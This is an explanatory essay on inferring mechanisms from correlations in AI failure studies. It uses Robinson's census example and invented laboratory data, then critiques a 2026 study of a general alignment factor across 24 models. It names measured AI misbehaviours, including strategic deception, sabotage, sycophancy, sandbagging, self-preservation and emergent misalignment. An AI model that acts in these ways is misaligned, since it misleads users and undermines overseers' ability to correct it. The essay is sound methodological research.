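# Correlation between AI models and mechanism within a model in the study of AI failures

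## What a correlation across models says about one model

An AI model can fail by inventing a source, agreeing with a user who is plainly wrong (sycophancy), or earning a high test score in a way the test's designers did not intend (reward hacking). To measure how often a model fails in one of these ways, researchers run it many times on a set of prompts or tasks. Each run is an episode, and the model's failure rate is the share of episodes in which it shows the failure.

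Researchers usually use a between-model correlation to check whether models with more of one failure also have more of another. This is a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1, calculated from the rates of the two failures across a set of models. At +1 the two rates rise together along a straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one rate falls steadily as the other rises.

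If models that often fail in small ways, such as flattering users, also tend to fail more often in grave ways, such as deceiving the people who supervise them, one might infer that a single process inside each model produces both kinds of failure. A small incident in a model would then be a warning of a grave one. This inference would be very useful if it were sound, because grave failures are rare and hard to test for, while small ones are common and easy to count. A laboratory that cured the small failures could also expect to cure some of the grave ones.

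The weak point is the inference from a correlation across models to a mechanism inside one. A within-model mechanism is a causal process inside one model that produces both failures, so that changing it changes both. Such a mechanism can produce a between-model correlation, but so can a common cause outside the individual model, meaning a factor that influences both measured quantities without either affecting the other. Possible common causes include the laboratory's training recipe (the data, objectives and procedures with which it trains a model), the size of the model, and the test itself. Social scientists have known about the same kind of problem with inferences about people since at least the 1930s, and most of what they worked out applies directly to models.

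### Laboratories, models and episodes

Data on failures come at three levels. The highest is the laboratory, or model family, which is a set of models from one developer that share a base model (a pretrained model from which the developer makes others by further training) or most of a training recipe. Each family contains individual models, and each model has its own episodes. A model is therefore both a member of a family and a group of episodes, because its failure rate is an average over hundreds or thousands of them.

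| Correlation over | One data point | Question at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | The average rates of one laboratory's models | Do laboratories whose models flatter more also release models that invent more sources? |
| Models | The two failure rates of one model | Does a model that flatters more tend to invent more sources? |
| Episodes of one model | One run, with each failure present or absent | Does this model invent sources in the same runs in which it flatters? |

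Epidemiologists distinguish two errors that come from confusing such levels. Diez Roux (2002), in *A glossary for multilevel analysis*, defined the ecological fallacy as drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups. Even if countries with higher average incomes have more road deaths, richer people within each country may be less likely to die on the road. The atomistic fallacy is the reverse error of inferring a relation among groups from a relation among individuals. For example, people with higher incomes may die less often of heart disease, while across countries mortality from heart disease rises with average income.

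Diez Roux traced the ecological fallacy partly to missing information about the lower level and partly to a subtler problem, that a variable at one level may measure something different from the variable of the same name at another. This second problem also affects studies of AI models. A single episode either contains an invented source or does not, but a model's rate of invented sources also depends on which prompts the researcher chose, how often the model declines to answer, and how strictly the grader counted. Two models can therefore differ in this rate for reasons unrelated to what happens in any single episode.

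### Robinson's study of illiteracy

The standard demonstration dates from 1950. At the time, sociologists often correlated properties of districts or cities, such as the percentage of immigrants and the crime rate. They wanted to learn about people, but used figures for areas because figures for individuals were not available. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, the American sociologist Robinson tested this substitution using the 1930 United States census, which gave him both kinds of figure. The census recorded race, birthplace and literacy for some 97 million people aged ten and over.

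| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Foreign birth | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, the correlation has the same sign at every level, but it is more than four times as large for the nine census divisions as for individuals. For foreign birth, the sign changes. About 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of people born in the country, so the individual correlation is positive, but the states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population could read. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data and that the state correlation for foreign birth is −0.46 instead of −0.53, which is still negative.

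The same people can yield such different correlations because the two calculations use different counts. Each division's residents can be sorted into a table with four cells: black and illiterate, black and literate, white and illiterate, white and literate. The correlation over individuals depends on the counts in those cells, whereas the correlation over divisions uses only the row and column totals, such as how many residents were black and how many were illiterate. Robinson pointed out that many different sets of cell counts fit the same totals, so the two correlations need not match.

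Robinson printed the inner cells for four of the nine divisions, all in the North and West, and anybody can work out the individual correlations from them. They lie between roughly 0.00 and 0.04. In the Middle Atlantic division 3.7% of black residents and 3.5% of white residents were illiterate, which is hardly a difference at all. In the country as a whole the figures were 16.3% and 2.7%. Somebody who knew only the 0.946 would have expected a large gap between black and white residents everywhere, and in these divisions would have been badly wrong. (The counts are in thousands and some are very small, so the second decimal place deserves little trust.)

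Both area correlations in the table are stronger across census divisions than across the smaller states, and Robinson argued that correlations generally strengthen as areas get larger. Averaging over many people removes most of the differences between individuals and leaves what the members of an area share. We should expect something similar with AI models. A correlation over laboratory averages will often be stronger than one over single models, and a correlation over models will often be stronger than any among episodes. A coefficient of 0.9 over model averages is therefore less impressive than the same coefficient over episodes.

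Robinson defined an ecological correlation as one in which each data point is a group and the variables are rates or averages that describe it. A correlation between models fits that definition. Robinson concluded that ecological correlations cannot be used in place of individual ones, and later statisticians have mostly agreed. Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, wrote that group data can estimate individual associations only in very rare situations. The mistake is still common. Kuppens and Pollet (2014), in *Mind the level*, criticised two psychological articles that had tested theories about individuals on data about nations. One reported a correlation of −0.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across nations, whereas meta-analyses of individuals find that more religious people are more satisfied.

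Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Response*, reanalysed the census used in the 1950 study to show what individual data alone leave out. Many readers had concluded from that study that only individual data are worth having. The reanalysis used a multilevel model, a regression that includes the person and the state at once and gives each state its own baseline, to predict the odds of being illiterate. The individual-level predictor was group (native white, foreign-born white or black American), and the state-level predictor was whether the state had Jim Crow laws, which segregated schools by race. The mix of groups in each state could not account for the large differences in illiteracy between states. Once the model allowed for those differences, the individual associations of illiteracy with race and birthplace became considerably weaker. The segregation laws were strongly associated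 with illiteracy, most strongly for black Americans, though Harvard Medical School's account of the work notes that illiteracy was also higher among whites in the states that had them.

Comparing the residents of a state cannot reveal the effect of a law that applies to all of them. The same problem arises with a laboratory's training recipe. If a laboratory trains all its models to please the people who rate their answers, comparing those models will reveal little about the effect of that choice, and studying episodes from one model will reveal nothing. The comparison has to include laboratories that chose otherwise. This is why the atomistic fallacy (also called "individualistic") deserves as much attention as the ecological one. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes an "individualistic primacy" among epidemiologists, the belief that associations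 among individuals are by nature closer to the truth. Researchers who find a mechanism linking two failures in a single model may be tempted by the same belief. Their finding may be entirely correct for that model, but the rates of the two failures may still be unrelated across models, for instance because some laboratories have trained hard against one failure and ignored the other.

### Splitting a correlation into two parts

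The relation between the levels has an exact form. Take a set of models from several laboratories and let x and y be their rates of two failures. Then

r_total = η_x η_y r_between + √(1−η_x²) √(1−η_y²) r_within

Here r_total is the ordinary correlation across all the models, regardless of who made them. r_between is the correlation across the laboratories' average rates, weighted by each laboratory's number of models. r_within is the correlation that remains after subtracting each laboratory's average rates from the rates of its models, which leaves only the differences among models from the same laboratory. η_x (eta) is the correlation ratio for x. Its square, η_x², is the share of the variance in x that lies between laboratories, and 1−η_x² is the share that lies among models from the same laboratory. η_x would be 0 if all laboratories had the same average rate of the failure, and 1 if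 rates differed between laboratories but not within them. η_y is the same ratio for the other failure.

The formula follows from how covariance, the measure of joint variation that a correlation puts on a scale from −1 to +1, splits across groups. The total covariance of x and y is the covariance of the group averages plus the average covariance within the groups. Dividing both sides by the standard deviations of x and y gives the equation above. Robinson rearranged it to put the ecological correlation on the left, and used it to ask when his colleagues' practice would have been legitimate. In the simplest case, where η_x and η_y are equal, the total correlation is a weighted average of r_between and r_within, so it can equal r_between only if r_within does too. People inside a single state would have to show as strong a relation as the whole country does, which Robinson considered contrary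 to all the available evidence.

An invented example shows how far the two parts can differ. Three laboratories, A, B and C, have each released three models, and a researcher has measured how often each model is sycophantic and how often it invents sources.

| Laboratory (invented) | Sycophancy, invented sources: model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Laboratory average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 14% | 12%, 12% | 14%, 10% | 12%, 12% |
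| B | 20%, 24% | 22%, 22% | 24%, 20% | 22%, 22% |
| C | 30%, 34% | 32%, 32% | 34%, 30% | 32%, 32% |

The correlation is +1 across the three laboratory averages and −1 within each laboratory, where the model that flatters most invents least. Differences between laboratories account for 600 of the 624 parts of the total variance in either rate, so η² is 0.96 for both failures and the remaining share is 0.04. The formula then gives a correlation across all nine models of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × (−1) = 0.92. A researcher who plots the nine models without separating them by laboratory sees an almost perfect upward line, and nearly all of it comes from differences between the laboratories.

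The pooled correlation depends heavily on how far apart the laboratories' averages are. Suppose the averages were 20%, 22% and 24%, with the same small differences among siblings. Half of the variance would then lie between laboratories, and the pooled correlation would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, even though the relation among siblings had not changed. A researcher could therefore move the pooled correlation from 0.92 to 0 just by choosing laboratories that resemble one another more closely.

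One possible explanation is that the three companies rewarded agreeable answers to different degrees, which raised both failures in B and raised them even more in C. Each company may then have tried to train sycophancy away, and its models, which now contradicted users more often, may have begun to support their contradictions with sources, some of them invented. In that case, a fourth model from C with even less sycophancy would probably invent more sources, although the pooled line predicts fewer. Other explanations would fit equally well, and the nine models amount to fewer than nine independent observations because each company made three of them.

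The nine models are an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within every subgroup. Such reversals also occur among real trained networks. People often mention Simpson's paradox together with the ecological fallacy, which is the error of inferring facts about individual units from the averages of their groups. Simpson's paradox is instead a pattern in the data, and it exists whether or not anyone draws a conclusion from it. It concerns units of one kind, here models, compared first all together and then within subgroups.

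The ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox can each occur without the other. The correlation between race and illiteracy falls from 0.946 for divisions to 0.203 for individuals without changing sign, yet reading the larger number as a fact about persons is still an ecological fallacy. In the case of foreign birth, the sign does reverse, but between the division averages and the individuals. The pooled correlation over individuals is positive, and the formula implies that the average correlation within divisions must be positive too, because the correlation between divisions is negative. Usage varies, and Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, treats the ecological fallacy as something of a special case of Simpson's paradox in which the grouping variable is the person.

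### From failure rates to episodes

Even if differences between laboratories are not an issue, for instance because the correlation holds within a single model family, the same problem arises within each model. The argument from small failures to grave ones still depends on inferring what happens in a model's individual episodes from its overall rates.

Kurz illustrates the step with an example from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. People who type fast make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, mostly because they are more practised. It doesn't follow that a given typist would make fewer mistakes by typing faster. Kurz simulated 50 typists on 50 occasions each. Across the 50 typists on a single occasion, the correlation between speed and errors was −0.70, while the correlations across each typist's own occasions clustered around +0.3. The correlation therefore depends on whether one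 compares typists or occasions. An AI model corresponds to a typist, and an episode to an occasion.

With typists the data for each occasion are at hand. In published tests of AI models they often are not, and sometimes they could not exist, because the researchers measured sycophancy on one set of prompts and invented sources on another. It is then useful to know what the rates alone allow. Let a be the share of episodes with one failure and b the share with the other, over the same set of episodes. The share with both lies somewhere between

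max(0, a+b−1) and min(a, b).

Duncan and Davis published these bounds in 1953. *An Application of Linear-Programming to Ecological Inference* (Claggett and Vanwingen, 1993) describes the method as giving, with certainty, the smallest and largest possible number of individuals with each combination of two traits, given only the totals. The two failures cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, which gives the upper limit. For the lower limit, suppose each failure occurs in 90 of 100 episodes. Ten episodes lack one failure and ten lack the other, so at most 20 lack at least one failure, and at least 80 must contain both. If the two rates add up to less than 100%, the failures need not overlap and the lower limit is zero.

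| Rate of one failure | Rate of the other | Both, at least | Both, if unrelated | Both, at most | Correlation over episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 4% | 20% | −0.25 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% | −0.11 to 1 |
| 20% | 1% | 0% | 0.2% | 1% | −0.05 to 0.20 |

If a model shows each of two failures in 20% of its episodes, the failures may occur together always, never, or only some of the time. High rates narrow the possible overlap. When both rates are 90%, the share of episodes with both failures must be between 80% and 90%, but the correlation across episodes could still be anything from slightly negative to perfect.

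The bottom row, with a small failure in one episode out of five and a grave one in one out of a hundred, is closest to the argument about small and grave incidents. In the best case for the idea of a warning, the grave failure occurs only in episodes that also contain the small one. Even then, the correlation over episodes is no more than 0.20, and 95% of the small failures come without a grave one. The same rates are also consistent with the worst case, in which the two never occur in the same episode.

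The two rates add up to at most 64% for each of the nine invented models, so the lower limit on their overlap is zero. The correlation of 0.92 is therefore possible even if no model ever flattered a user and invented a source in the same run.

Statisticians have tried to get more precise estimates than these bounds, but their methods always require an assumption. Leo Goodman's regression method, also from 1953, assumes that individuals of one type behave alike in every group. Here, that would mean every model has the same chance as the others of inventing a source in a sycophantic episode, and likewise in an episode without sycophancy. To estimate these two chances, one fits a straight line to the models' rates of invented sources against their rates of sycophancy, and reads off its values at 0% and 100% sycophancy. For the nine invented models, the line gives a 2% chance of an invented source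 without sycophancy and a 94% chance with it. Fitted to laboratory A alone, it gives 24% and −76%. A negative probability is impossible, so the assumption must be false for laboratory A, and there is no reason to trust the 94% either.

The same assumption failed in the 1968 American presidential election. Surveys after the election found that black voters were less likely than others to have supported the segregationist George Wallace. Yet he received more of the vote in regions with more black residents, so a line through those regions would wrongly suggest that black voters supported him. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, in commentary reported by Harvard Medical School, concluded that other voters must have been more likely to choose Wallace when they lived in districts with many black residents. Something similar is quite possible in AI models. For example, a training recipe that makes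 sycophancy frequent might also raise the rate of invented sources in episodes without any sycophancy.

### From co-occurrence to mechanism

A researcher with access to the episodes can count how often the two failures coincide, without needing the bounds. If the failures coincide more often than expected by chance, that is better evidence than any between-model correlation because it concerns one model. It still does not establish a mechanism, because the prompts differ between episodes.

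In another example with invented numbers, a model receives equal numbers of easy and hard prompts. An easy prompt asks for a well-known fact. A hard one comes from a user who is attached to a mistaken theory and wants references for it. The model never fails on easy prompts. On hard prompts it flatters in 40% of episodes and independently invents a source in 40%, so it does both in 16%. Over all episodes, each failure occurs in 20% and both occur together in 8%, compared with the 4% expected if they were independent. The correlation over all episodes is 0.25, but it is zero among the hard prompts, so it comes entirely from the mix of prompts. Prompt difficulty is a common cause here, as the laboratory was among the nine models.

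Running the model many times on the same prompt is sensible because it removes this explanation, but it may leave others. For instance, if the first sentence of an answer happens to accept the user's theory, that could lead to both failures later on. This could be described as a shared mechanism or as sycophancy causing invention, and counting more answers will not decide between the two descriptions.

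The absence of co-occurrence does not rule out a shared mechanism either. A model might have a single tendency to produce whatever the user seems to want, which would lead it to flatter when asked for an opinion and to invent references when asked for them. If no prompt asked for both, the two failures would never occur in the same episode, even though they had the same cause. So a correlation over episodes is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared mechanism within the model, and its absence may only reflect the choice of prompts in the test.

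The way to test for a mechanism is to change one thing and observe the other. A researcher can take two copies of a model, train one to flatter less, leave the other alone, and compare how often each invents sources on the same prompts. Or the researcher can remove the user's stated opinion from a randomly chosen half of the prompts and change nothing else. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly while it produces an answer. In each case the researcher decides which episodes receive the change, so that choice doesn't depend on an unknown common cause.

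Training a model against sycophancy may teach it to decline more requests, and a model that answers less will also invent fewer sources, even if the two failures have no particular link. Measuring a third behaviour that should stay the same helps to check for this. If sycophancy falls and invented sources do not, the two failures may still share a process. The training may have changed only the final stage, where the model words its agreement, and missed an earlier stage on which both failures depend. Ruling out a shared process would require changing that process itself, which requires some idea of what it is.

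A correlation across models can be useful for prediction even if its cause is unknown. A customer who knows only two models' rates of small failures may reasonably choose the one with the lower rate, provided that the correlation between small and serious failures holds among models like those two. The cause matters when a laboratory acts on the small failures. If a training recipe produces both kinds of failure and the laboratory trains away only the small ones, the model's rate of serious failures will stay the same, and its low rate of small failures will be a poor guide to it.

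## A general alignment factor across 24 frontier models

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) extended the comparison of models from two failures to 37 behaviours. They tested 24 frontier models on 904 scenarios and found that models that scored well on one behaviour mostly scored well on the others. A single number per model summarised most of the differences. They called it a general alignment factor and likened it to g, the general factor that psychologists have computed from intelligence tests since Charles Spearman's work in 1904. Only one behaviour, self-preservation, did not fit the pattern. Petrova and Burden suggested that training on one property may therefore improve others, so developers might not have to work on each separately. They based this prediction about what happens inside a model on a comparison between models.

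OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each made four of the models, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral each made three, and xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot each made one. The scenarios fell into six categories: non-manipulation (239 scenarios), honesty (217), scheming (covert pursuit of a model's own goals, 166), safety (104), corrigibility (acceptance of human correction, 103), and robustness against attacks (75). In a typical scenario, a user wants help polishing the finances of a company that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user replies that Uber lost money too, and later mentions having raised $2 million before. The model passes if it keeps to its assessment and fails if it gives in without new evidence.

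Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 read each conversation and scored it from 1 to 5, with higher scores being better. The models' averages ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. To check the judge, Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations. The average human score correlated at 0.84 with Opus 4.5's, and the two differed by 0.54 points on average. The raters and Opus 4.5 agreed much less on which specific faults a conversation contained. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored about 450 conversations, and their scores correlated at 0.77 and 0.72 with Opus 4.5's. All three judges scored the Claude models higher by similar margins, so there was no sign that Opus 4.5 favoured models from its own family.

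### What the analysis computes

Factor analysis starts from the correlations among many measurements and looks for a few unobserved quantities that could account for them. With one factor, the model is

x_ij = λ_j f_i + e_ij

Here x_ij is the score of model i on behaviour j, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the models. The model's factor score is f_i, and the loading λ_j measures how strongly behaviour j is related to the factor. The remainder e_ij is specific to the behaviour and unrelated to the other remainders. Any two behaviours j and k should therefore correlate at λ_j λ_k. The 37 loadings have to account for 666 correlations, so a one-factor model can easily fail.

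Petrova and Burden used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to find the weighted sum of the 37 behaviour scores that varies most across models. This method does not separate what behaviours share from what is specific to each, so it tends to make the factor look somewhat larger. They first dropped 27 scenarios on which all models had the same score, then averaged each model's scores on the remaining scenarios for each behaviour, which gave a table of 37 behaviours by 24 models. Each behaviour contributes a variance of 1, for a total of 37. The first component accounted for 22.28 of this total, or 60.2%, and the second for 7.8%.

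| Behaviour | Loading on the first component | Share of its variance |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 0.963 | 93% |
| Long-horizon sabotage | 0.928 | 86% |
| Sycophancy | 0.885 | 78% |
| Power-seeking | 0.737 | 54% |
| Corrigibility | 0.468 | 22% |
| Evaluation awareness | 0.365 | 13% |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.232 | 5% |
| Self-preservation | −0.113 | 1% |

Strategic deception has a loading of 0.963 and the behaviour labelled "deception" has a loading of 0.955, so the two should correlate at 0.963 × 0.955 = 0.92. The observed correlation was 0.93.

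The data do not support Petrova and Burden's suggestion that self-preservation might be opposed to general alignment. With 24 independent models, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.40 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level. Self-preservation's loading on the general factor is −0.113, and its most negative correlation with any other behaviour is −0.26. The direction is also doubtful. Petrova and Burden wrote that models high on the factor show less self-preserving behaviour, but their rubric awards 5 points for supporting a kill switch. Unless they reversed these scores, a negative loading means that models higher on the factor did slightly worse on questions about their own shutdown. A safer conclusion is that a model's answers to such questions reveal little about its other scores.

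A factor computed across models summarises how those models differ and is not a part of any of them. If all 24 models had the same mechanism for honesty, working equally well in each, it would not contribute to the factor because it would not make their scores differ. Scores near the top of the scale also leave little variation to analyse. On evaluation awareness, the average was 4.83 and the best and worst models were only 0.60 points apart, so its low loading may just mean that the scenarios were too easy. Adding ten very different models to the sample could change every loading without any change in the original 24.

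### Estimating 37 loadings from 24 models

After rescaling, the 24 scores on each behaviour sum to zero, so any 23 of them determine the last. The correlation matrix of the 37 behaviours therefore has rank 23 at most, and at least 14 of its 37 eigenvalues (the variances of the successive components) are exactly zero. The total variance of 37 is spread over at most 23 components, so their variances average at least 1.6 instead of 1, and chance makes the largest much larger than that. Petrova and Burden allowed for this with parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random numbers. The first eigenvalue was below 5.34, about 14% of the variance, in 95% of the random datasets. The observed first eigenvalue was 22.28, so the small sample did not create the general factor.

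The finer details are much less certain. The matrix is rank-deficient and so has no inverse, which rules out the usual maximum-likelihood factor analysis and, as Petrova and Burden acknowledged, the standard tests of whether a sample is adequate. Smaller factors are hard to tell from noise. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54. The 24 models are not independent, but even if they were, the 95% interval for a single pair with that correlation would run from about 0.18 to 0.77.

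Petrova and Burden drew confidence from the agreement of several indicators: 95.3% of the correlations were positive, their mean was 0.54, and Cronbach's alpha, a measure of whether items vary together, was 0.978. These all summarise one correlation matrix, and alpha adds no information beyond the mean correlation and the number of items. For k items with mean correlation r, standardised alpha equals kr / (1 + (k−1)r), which is 0.978 for 37 items and a mean of 0.54. With a mean correlation of only 0.2, alpha would still be 0.90.

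Repeating the analysis without some of the models is more informative. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found five factors in 25 models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves, then repeated the analysis 17 times, each time leaving out one developer's models. Most of the structure survived, but the verbosity factor matched the original poorly when OpenAI's four models were left out.

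The single factor did not reappear in a study of more models with different tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. Strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01). Two of the benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests correlated at about −0.7 with one that rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. None of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours is about needless refusal, and their general factor would probably have been weaker if they had included several that were.

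### What could produce the factor

Scores on different mental tests correlate positively, which is one of the most reliable findings in psychology, and psychologists still disagree about the cause. Language models' scores on capability tests show the same pattern. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) attributed 65.6% of the variance in 12 tests to a general factor, although a statistical model with only that factor fitted the data poorly. Capability is one possible cause of the alignment factor, since the two correlated at 0.72 across 19 of Petrova and Burden's 24 models. Several other explanations are also compatible with their correlations.

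One possible explanation for the general factor is a single internal disposition, something like a general tendency to behave well, that is stronger in some models than in others. If so, changing it in one model should shift nearly all the behaviours in proportion to their loadings, and variants of one model should differ mainly along one dimension. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, came close to testing this. They used instructions, examples or further training to push three models towards one trait at a time, and measured the effect on other traits. A factor analysis of each model's 73 to 89 variants found the same three factors in all three models. Sycophancy loaded on the same factor as narcissism and power-seeking, while honesty and cooperation loaded together on a different one. Training a model to be more cooperative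 also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

These results are evidence against a single disposition, but they are not decisive. The models were smaller than most of the frontier models, and Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average effect before the factor analysis, which could hide a general shift. Self-preservation again loaded weakly on all the factors, but training could change it. Of the harmless-looking traits, claiming sentience was the one that raised self-preservation most when models were trained on it.

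The developer's overall effort on safety training could also produce the factor. A company with a large safety team may address sycophancy, privacy and resistance to attacks separately, using different methods for each. Its models would then score well on all three without any common mechanism. Petrova and Burden raised the possibility that developers apply similar training to different objectives. Their published averages imply that about 85% of the variance in overall score lies between developers, compared with about 35% if models were assigned to developers at random. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because models from one company also share base models and a house style. If effort is the cause, the behaviours should be nearly uncorrelated among models that received equal effort, and training against one failure alone should not change the others.

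The judge is another possible source. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which an overall impression of a person influences ratings of that person's separate qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test for the same bias in language models that changes one quality of an object and asks the model to rate an unrelated one. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an AI judge rated answers on five criteria and overall, and its scores for style correlated perfectly with its overall scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that AI graders of student essays showed about half as much halo when they scored each quality in a separate call. He found no credible evidence that their halo exceeded that of trained human raters.

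Petrova and Burden's judge scored each conversation on only one behaviour, so one impression of a text could not affect several scores for that text. But models have recognisable styles, and a judge that favours careful, well-organised prose may score the same model slightly higher on all 37 behaviours. The comparison with human raters does not rule this out, because the judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.54 points per conversation, while the standard deviation of the 24 models' overall scores is only about 0.48. Averaging over hundreds of scenarios largely cancels random errors, but not errors that depend on a model's style.

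Researchers could test for such a bias by having different judges score different behaviours. If the correlation between sycophancy and privacy were much weaker when different judges scored them, the judge would be responsible for much of the factor. At least one judge should be human, because AI judges may share preferences. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's. A second AI judge from the same model family would be a particularly weak check. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that AI judges disagreed 2.17 times more across model families than within them.

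The study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues offers some evidence that strong correlations do not require a common judge. Two benchmarks of harmful requests correlated at 0.89, although one used a general AI judge and the other a specially trained model. But the only two benchmarks that look for fixed phrases in the answer instead of using a judge define the third factor, so that factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

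The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without a general cause. Suppose each behaviour depends on a random selection of N small, independent causes. If behaviour j depends on a fraction p_j of them and behaviour k on a fraction p_k, the two share about p_j p_k N causes. Dividing that number by the product of their standard deviations, √(p_j N) and √(p_k N), gives an expected correlation of √(p_j p_k). A single factor with loadings √p_j would produce the same correlations. On this account, strategic deception would depend on 93% of the causes and sandbagging on 5%. In a language model, the causes might be thousands of small choices about training examples, filters and instructions to raters.

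*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) argued that correlations between tests cannot distinguish Thomson's account from a general factor. Experiments on training could distinguish the two. If Thomson's account holds, removing a small group of training examples should shift only some behaviours, and which ones shift should depend on the group removed. Under his account, it is also true that no single change inside the model would reproduce the whole pattern of loadings.

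In the mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), abilities begin as independent and reinforce one another as they develop. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Once growth has stopped, the level of ability i is

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

K_i is the level ability i would reach alone, M_ij is the help it receives from ability j, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. If the 37 limits K_i were independent and equally variable, and every M_ij were as little as 0.0235, any two behaviours would correlate at about 0.54, the average that Petrova and Burden observed.

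Habits in a language model could support each other in this way during training. For example, learning to admit uncertainty may make it easier for a model to learn not to invent sources. If so, the correlations should be weak early in training and grow later, which developers could check by testing copies of many models saved at different stages of training. Strengthening one habit early should also gradually improve others as training continues. If the habits instead came from a single disposition, changing it directly could affect many behaviours at once, without further training.

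### Differences between models and processes within one

Peter Molenaar argued in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004) that differences between people have the same structure as changes within one person only under strict conditions, known as ergodicity. Everyone must follow the same process, and the statistical properties of that process must stay constant over time. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden similarly argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that people's test scores may differ because the people differ in g, even if g does not produce any one person's answers. A factor model that fits well across people is compatible with many structures within them.

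The argument also applies to AI models, though constancy over time is less of a problem than with people because a released model with fixed weights does not learn or age between runs. The assumption of a common process is more doubtful, since the 24 models differ in architecture, size and training recipe. More simply, a released model's factor score is fixed, so it cannot explain why the model deceives a user in one episode and not in the next.

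Some researchers nevertheless infer a shared mechanism directly from the factor. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations from five model families on harmful requests in ten languages. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, and they concluded from this that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. On a second dataset the ratio was only 3.31, which they considered borderline. Their conclusion may still be right. They also cited experiments on models' internal activity in which refusal depended on a single direction, and those experiments bear directly on mechanism, unlike the eigenvalues.

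One good reply to Molenaar, which Adolf and Fried made in 2019, is that ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for carrying a result from groups to individuals. A correlation may hold at both levels even if other features of the process differ, so researchers should compare the levels before rejecting the inference. Hunter and colleagues made an unusual comparison of this kind, using correlations between traits across people to predict how training a model on one trait would affect another. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.32, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. Differences between individuals can therefore help predict changes within a model, but in this case only a little.

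Another reply is that differences between models are worth explaining in themselves, since customers have to choose between models. Borsboom and colleagues accepted causal claims about differences between people, but objected to treating such claims as descriptions of a process in each person.

### Prediction without a mechanism

Petrova and Burden also proposed a use for the factor that needs no mechanism. Evaluators could test a new model on a few well-chosen behaviours and predict the rest, including behaviours that nobody has tested yet. Knowing a model's factor score multiplies the standard deviation of the prediction error by √(1−λ²), where λ is the behaviour's loading on the factor. This multiplier is 0.47 for sycophancy, which cuts the uncertainty by about half, and 0.97 for sandbagging, which barely reduces it. These figures are probably too optimistic for a new model because they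 come from the same 24 models that produced the loadings. For an untested behaviour, nobody knows the loading in advance.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested such predictions by choosing questions using three quarters of their models and applying them to the remaining quarter. Three tests of 25 questions each, one per factor, ranked the held-out models much as the full benchmarks did, with rank correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. These predictions required no theory of why the models differed. However, the models were divided at random, so many of the held-out models were closely related to those used to choose the questions. The short tests also predicted scores on the same benchmarks, which is easier than predicting behaviour in use.

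Predictions of this kind depend on models being trained in similar ways. Hunter and colleagues found that the side effects of training a model on example answers were easiest to predict from the same training applied to other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Reinforcement learning towards the same trait in the same model predicted them less well, at 0.42. Changing the training method therefore weakened the prediction more than changing the model did. A general factor estimated from today's models may work well for their immediate successors but fail for the first model trained by a new method, and its past success would not show this in advance.

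### One dimension or a thousand

David Africa and Geoffrey Irving reject the idea of a single dimension in *Thousand-dimensional structure* (2026), an Alignment Forum post for the research group Resolution. They begin with evidence that changing one behaviour of a model can change many others. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow fault such as writing insecure code. They attribute such links to the text models learn from. Someone who writes malicious code may be malicious in other ways, so a model that predicts text well will learn to associate malicious code with other malicious behaviour.

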